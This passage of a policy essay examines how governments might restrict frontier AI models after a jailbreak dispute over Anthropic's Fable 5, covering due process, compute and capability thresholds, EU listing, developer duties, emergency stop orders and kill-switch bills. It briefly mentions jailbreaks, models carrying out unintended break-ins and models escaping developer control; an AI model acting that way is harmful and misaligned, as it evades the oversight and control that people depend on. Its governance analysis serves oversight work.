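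Officials can also act first and hold the hearing later in a real emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize poultry that its inspectors thought was rotten without first hearing from the owner. The owner could still go to court afterwards and argue that the poultry had been fine. Anthropic got negotiations, which are different from a chance to prove officials wrong.

### Making policy one order at a time

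The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) that an agency does not have to write a general rule before it acts against one company. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers profit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising, although no rule prohibited such purchases. The Court upheld the decision, reasoning that an agency may face a problem it did not foresee, may not yet know enough to write a firm rule, or may face cases too varied for one rule to cover.

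Those reasons all fit frontier AI quite well. But the commission had held proceedings and published an opinion, so other companies could read why the managers lost and adjust. In an earlier round of the case in 1943, the Court had held that judges must assess an agency's order on the reasons the agency gave at the time. Under that principle, the government could not later cite jailbreaks to defend an order that Lutnick had justified only by military-intelligence risk. The exemption for export controls makes it hard for a company to get that kind of review.

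Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that one-off decisions can add up to a rule before anyone has chosen it. He describes two rules that might emerge, one restricting a model only if it gives adversaries something they cannot already get elsewhere, and the other restricting any model with a sensitive capability. The first rule would probably have left Fable 5 unrestricted, if Anthropic's comparison tests are right. The second could cover nearly every frontier model, but Hoefer takes seriously the argument that a government needs it because it cannot take a capability back once it has spread. Other developers can't tell from Lutnick's letters which rule he was applying.

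### The European rules

European law gives a named company more explicit procedural rights. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, EU institutions must hear a person before taking an individual measure that would harm them, and must give reasons for their decisions. A measure must also be proportionate, which means it must suit its aim and go no further than necessary. The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models at least ten working days to respond before a restriction, unless the matter is too urgent to wait, in which case they are heard afterwards.

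These rights apply even in security cases. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled an order that had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman suspected of financing terrorism. The judges accepted that a warning would have let him move his money, but the EU had never given him the evidence afterwards either. (The Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine on a question of jurisdiction, so its judgment did not turn on these rights.)

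Being named can help a company in the EU's courts. A company can directly challenge a decision addressed to it, but it often has to challenge a general law indirectly, through a case in a national court.

### Should law be general?

The principled objection to Lutnick's letter predates all of these cases. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. The first is to have no general rules and decide each dispute as it arises. Rex's subjects can't find any pattern in his decisions, so they can't plan their lives around them. AI developers had much the same complaint in June.

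The economist Friedrich Hayek was more worried about favouritism. He argued that people are free when government binds itself to rules announced in advance, because they can then predict how it will use its power. If lawmakers do not know whom a rule will affect, they also cannot easily use it to reward friends or punish critics. An order that names a company lacks this protection, and Anthropic's long feud with the administration made people suspicious of this order.

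The argument for orders that single out one product is that general rules take time to write and some dangers depend on facts about that product. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case for stopping the exports first and settling the technical dispute later. Just Security, which criticised the secrecy of the June letter, conceded that Commerce may have no alternative to such letters unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

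That reply justifies individual orders only when they apply a standard. When the FAA grounded the 737-8, it named one company's aircraft under a safety law that applied to every manufacturer. Hayek did not object to officials applying a general rule to a particular case.

General wording doesn't guarantee fairness either. In 1902 Germany adopted a tariff with a special rate for brown or dappled cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level and grazed for at least a month each year above 800 metres. The tariff did not mention Switzerland, but the rate was clearly meant for Swiss cattle.

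## Rules that use criteria, lists or duties on the developer instead

A rule that names no model still needs a way to determine which models it covers. Most AI laws so far are based on the computing power used in training. Officials could also test what a model can do, or regulate the company rather than its individual models. All of these options are slower than a letter like Lutnick's, and they differ a lot in whether they punish disclosure, what they signal and how quickly they go out of date.

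### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before they start it, because they have to pay for them.

A compute threshold gives developers little incentive to hide what their models can do. If a developer discovers that its model is alarmingly good at hacking, hiding the result doesn't change the number of operations used to train it, so the same rules apply. Customers also learn very little from knowing that a model crosses the threshold, except that it was expensive to train.

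Compute is a rough measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate every year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a model took 10^26 operations to train, a developer two years later could match it with an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25. The new model would be just as capable, but SB 53 would not cover it. Eight months after that, an equally capable model could be trained with too few operations to meet the EU's threshold either. The estimate is uncertain, and it is based on how well models predict text rather than how well they hack, but it is clear enough that the compute needed is falling.

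Compute thresholds also apply equally to models with and without safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so any compute threshold covers both or neither.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler seem right to argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Lawmakers have also planned for some updating. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year.

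### Capability tests

Officials worried about hacking could set a threshold on a test of hacking ability. This is the most informative kind of rule, because a model that meets the threshold has shown the ability that concerns people.

Choosing the threshold is hard. Suppose Commerce had restricted every model that passed at least 70% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks. The rule would have covered GPT-5.5, which passed 71.4%, but not Mythos Preview, which passed 68.6% and was the model that had originally alarmed officials in Washington. That gap of under three points may be mostly chance. Officials would need several tests, repeated runs and some judgement for models near the threshold, which would make the rule less automatic.

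Developers who test their own models have a strong incentive not to look hard for problems. Government testing mostly removes that incentive but requires enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to test before release, as OpenAI proposes, is effective only if CAISI can keep pace with every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

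Unlike rules that name models, these rules still apply when a version number changes, but they cover more models as cheaper ones improve. Once a small model can pass a test that only one frontier model passed a year earlier, officials have to restrict much of the market, raise the threshold or accept that the ability has become common. The tests also stop being useful over time, as OpenAI's first exploit-writing test did with Astra.

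### A published export classification

Commerce could write a capability or compute threshold into its export rules, as Mayer Brown suggested. Every developer would then check its own models against the published description, as makers of chips and machine tools already do.

In January 2020, BIS used the temporary category that Mayer Brown had in mind to restrict software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite images. The entry listed four technical features and covered only software with all four. It named no product or company. Entries in this category lapse after a year unless BIS extends them or moves them to a permanent one.

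Satellite software is easier to describe than a frontier model, since an engineer can check whether a program has the four features. A closer precedent is the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not open models, which anyone could download, or closed models less powerful than the best open model. It excluded these weaker closed models because restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better one. The exclusion could therefore expand as open models improved, without BIS having to rewrite the rule.

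A general classification rule would send a much weaker signal about any one company than Lutnick's letter did, but it would leave just as much doubt about whether remote use of a model counts as an export.

### The EU's list of models with systemic risk

The AI Act combines a threshold with a list of names. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception that doesn't pose systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

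The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider published criteria, including the model's size, its test results and how many people and businesses use it. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

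Any complete list is bound to be long. By June 2025, the research institute Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers above the threshold, starting with GPT-4, which is weak by current standards. Being listed with dozens of other models carries almost none of the stigma that attached to Fable 5, but such a long list also does little to help customers identify unusually dangerous models.

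Listing a model under the AI Act adds testing, security and reporting duties, which the developer's main rivals share, but leaves the model on the market. The developer therefore has much less reason to fear the list than an order naming its model. Most models get onto the list because of their compute rather than anything the developer admitted. Designation, the other route onto the list, is riskier for an honest company because its published test results can support the decision.

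The Commission has partly dealt with the problem of new names. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as the same model however its developer changes it after the main training run. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would therefore count as one model. Whether Fable 5.1 was a different model would depend on whether Anthropic had started a new training run, not on the version number.

### Duties on the developer

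In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose largely replacing rules that pick out models with rules for large developers, identified by a test such as yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from what a company does as a whole, such as how it protects its model weights and uses unreleased models internally. A rule that applies only when a particular model crosses a threshold can miss these activities.

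Such rules mostly require a developer to write a safety framework, follow it and let somebody check. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus forming on the first two steps. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws along these lines, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Outside checking may also arrive soon. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

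A duty on the company works well for disclosure because it applies whatever the developer's tests find. It also continues to apply when the developer releases a new model, which can happen every two months. And it reveals little about any single model, since every large developer has the same duties.

The choice of company test still matters because a lab that spends billions on research but sells nothing would escape a revenue test but not a spending test. A small company that builds something dangerous cheaply could escape both. A draft statute by Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the resulting version, but many of those people would be far too small for a rule aimed at large companies.

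Auditing a company against its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. A developer can fail the audit by running nine tests after promising ten specific ones, but it can hardly fail if it promised only "appropriate testing". Regulators can prevent this by setting a minimum that every framework must meet. California's latest recommendations move toward this by calling for baseline standards set by the state, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

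The main objection to relying on company-wide duties alone is that they work too slowly in an emergency. If CAISI discovered that anyone could use a publicly sold model to shut down hospitals, a later audit wouldn't help, and a fine for breaking the framework would come long after the damage. Company-wide duties make such emergencies less likely, but someone still needs the power to stop a particular model immediately, and the order has to identify that model.

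### Limits on an emergency stop

American courts can already restrain one party urgently, but their power to do so is limited. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing from the other side, but the judge must describe the harm in the order and explain why it could not wait. The order expires within 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it only once without the restrained party's consent. That party can ask the court to lift the order on two days' notice.

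An emergency order against an AI model could work similarly. Commerce would name the model, describe what it did and in which test, and state what would end the restriction. Officials might have to keep some of the evidence from the public, but they could show it to the developer. The order would lapse after, say, 14 days unless officials renewed it based on evidence gathered since it was issued. They should not be able to let the order lapse and then immediately reissue it.

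Under this design, officials would act first and then have those 14 days to try the same technique on comparable models, so testing wouldn't delay action. This is a reasonable burden, since Anthropic reported results for eight other models within about two weeks. If rivals' models did the same thing, officials would have to restrict those too or drop the case.

The expiry date also changes a developer's incentives. In the earlier worked example, with a 10% chance of exposure, publishing a danger was worth −15 to the developer, hiding it was worth −10 and never testing was worth −5. Suppose that expiry cuts the cost of an order from 100 to 40:

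- Publishing is worth 5 − (20% × 40) = −3.
- Hiding is worth −10% × (50 + 50% × 40) = −7.
- Never testing is worth −10% × 50% × 40 = −2.

Publishing is now better than hiding, but still slightly worse than never testing. Suppose officials also give a developer that is first to report a danger a few days to fix it before they restrict the model, and this lowers the chance of an order from 20% to 15%. Publishing is then worth 5 − 6 = −1, which makes it the best choice.

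The numbers are still invented, but they illustrate why the two protections work better together. A grace period leaves the public exposed while the developer works on a repair, so officials could reasonably refuse one if attackers were already using the flaw.

An order can only be as precise as the developer's controls, which is why June's restriction on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone. If developers could quickly switch off one ability or cut off one group of customers, officials would have a milder option. Bureau of AI also cautions against assuming that a shutdown procedure works before anyone has tested it.

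### A severity scale for jailbreaks

An emergency order also needs a standard for how serious a finding must be to justify one. After the June dispute, Anthropic observed that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. The scale it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Two measure what the attacker gains, and two measure how soon the jailbreak could become a real-world problem.

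Anthropic did not publish scores for Amazon's finding, but the known facts suggest roughly these:

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts, beyond what other available tools can do | Low, if Anthropic's comparison tests are right |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Probably low, since it mostly found flaws in code |
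| Ease of weaponization | It takes little skill or effort to turn into an attack | Mixed, because the prompt was simple but an attack would take more work |
| Discoverability | The technique is widely known | Low at first, then high once the press had described it |

The result depends heavily on the formula for combining the four scores. If the scores count equally, a harmless trick that everyone knows could rate as high as a very harmful one that only a few experts can use. If a low capability gain caps the total, Amazon's finding was minor from the start. The June proposal gave no formula, and Anthropic expected the scale to change as partners commented on it.

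Measuring how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools is sensible, but a jailbreak's score will fall as several companies release equally dangerous models, because jailbreaking any one of them then adds less to what attackers can already do. A regulator would therefore need to assess the models together as well as each jailbreak.

Anthropic planned to apply the scale itself, to decide how quickly to respond. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers were already using against power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The scale is useful for sorting reports, but a developer has an interest in giving flaws in its own product low scores. Anthropic's partners are not neutral either, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell its models alongside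 their own.

The scale would be more useful to the government if CAISI scored each serious finding independently and published the result. If it had already done this, Lutnick could have cited a score in his letter, and Anthropic could have disputed it criterion by criterion.

### The unpublished federal framework

The executive order that Trump signed a week before the launch of Fable 5 relies on a criterion. It told several departments to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities, which would determine what counts as a "covered frontier model", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such models 30 days before release.

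The June letter came too early for any of this to apply. The Brennan Center noted that Commerce acted against Anthropic before officials could have rolled out the testing process. Two weeks later, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complained that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved, and he thought that included the administration.

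The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress. In mid-October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. They have much less reason to hide the subjects of the tests or the score that makes a model "covered". If the threshold is secret, a developer cannot tell whether a frank result will delay it by a month, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated two companies alike. In those respects the framework is little better than an order that names one model, even though it is formally a general rule.

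The Center for American Progress gives an extreme example of how officials could abuse this secrecy. They could approve one party's national committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to a model before an election and reject the other party's committee.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has several possible replacements, though none was law as of early December. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that share a basic design, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals mainly with emergencies. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft.

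| Proposal | Who finds the danger | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | When it judges the model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Before release, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | When the model seems unacceptably dangerous, or in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers reporting incidents | When the model takes a risky action its developer did not intend |
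| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators | When it poses an imminent risk of very large harm |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act comes closest to regulating companies instead of models. When she and Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July, a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte quoted a cosponsor praising it for tying coverage to a developer's AI research spending. That version required developers to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new frontier model and to tell the government about critical safety incidents. Violations could cost up to $1 million per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This daily penalty deters developers from hiding information far more than California's single penalty of the same size. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might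 still have trouble predicting what would get a model blocked.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for every advanced model before release. Developers could no longer avoid trouble by not testing, since an untested model presumably wouldn't be approved. Any dispute like the one over Fable 5 would also happen before customers depended on the model. The drawback is that, at Anthropic's recent pace, the regulator would have to approve about six versions of Opus a year, plus the company's other models and those of other developers.

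The SAFE AI Act, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, so officials would depend much less on voluntary disclosure. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability gives developers a strong reason to prevent break-ins like those of July, but it could also make the next company hesitate to tell a victim who hasn't noticed a break-in.

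Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. Until the rest took effect, officials could stop a model without the standards and evaluations meant to guide them, much as Lutnick did. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise "due process" and limit the emergency power to models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but they mention no expiry date for such an order. Beyer says they are still seeking comments on the text, and an expiry date would be easy to add.

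Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

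*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) explained that the order would depend on a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. That describes July's break-ins well, but it doesn't fit the June case, in which people persuaded Fable 5 to do something and nobody lost control of it. If Congress passed only this bill, the law would not cover the kind of danger that led to the order against Anthropic.

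Anthropic's draft bill sets the highest threshold for blocking a model. Officials could block one only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

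The draft at least specifies what officials must show, and Amazon's finding would almost certainly not have met that standard. But it is hard to prove in advance that a flaw will cause $1 billion in damage, and once a risk is imminent, there may be little time to act. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in making a repeat of June unlikely.

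Under any of these proposals, an order to stop one model would have to identify it, usually by name. But officials would be applying a general standard, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737-8.

These limits would matter little if officials could avoid them by using another power. A Commerce Secretary who found a new emergency power too demanding could send another is-informed letter under the export rules, with no hearing and no end date. The Center for American Progress proposes that disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override should apply to any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". Without a provision like that, officials in a hurry would probably choose a power with fewer limits than the emergency stop.
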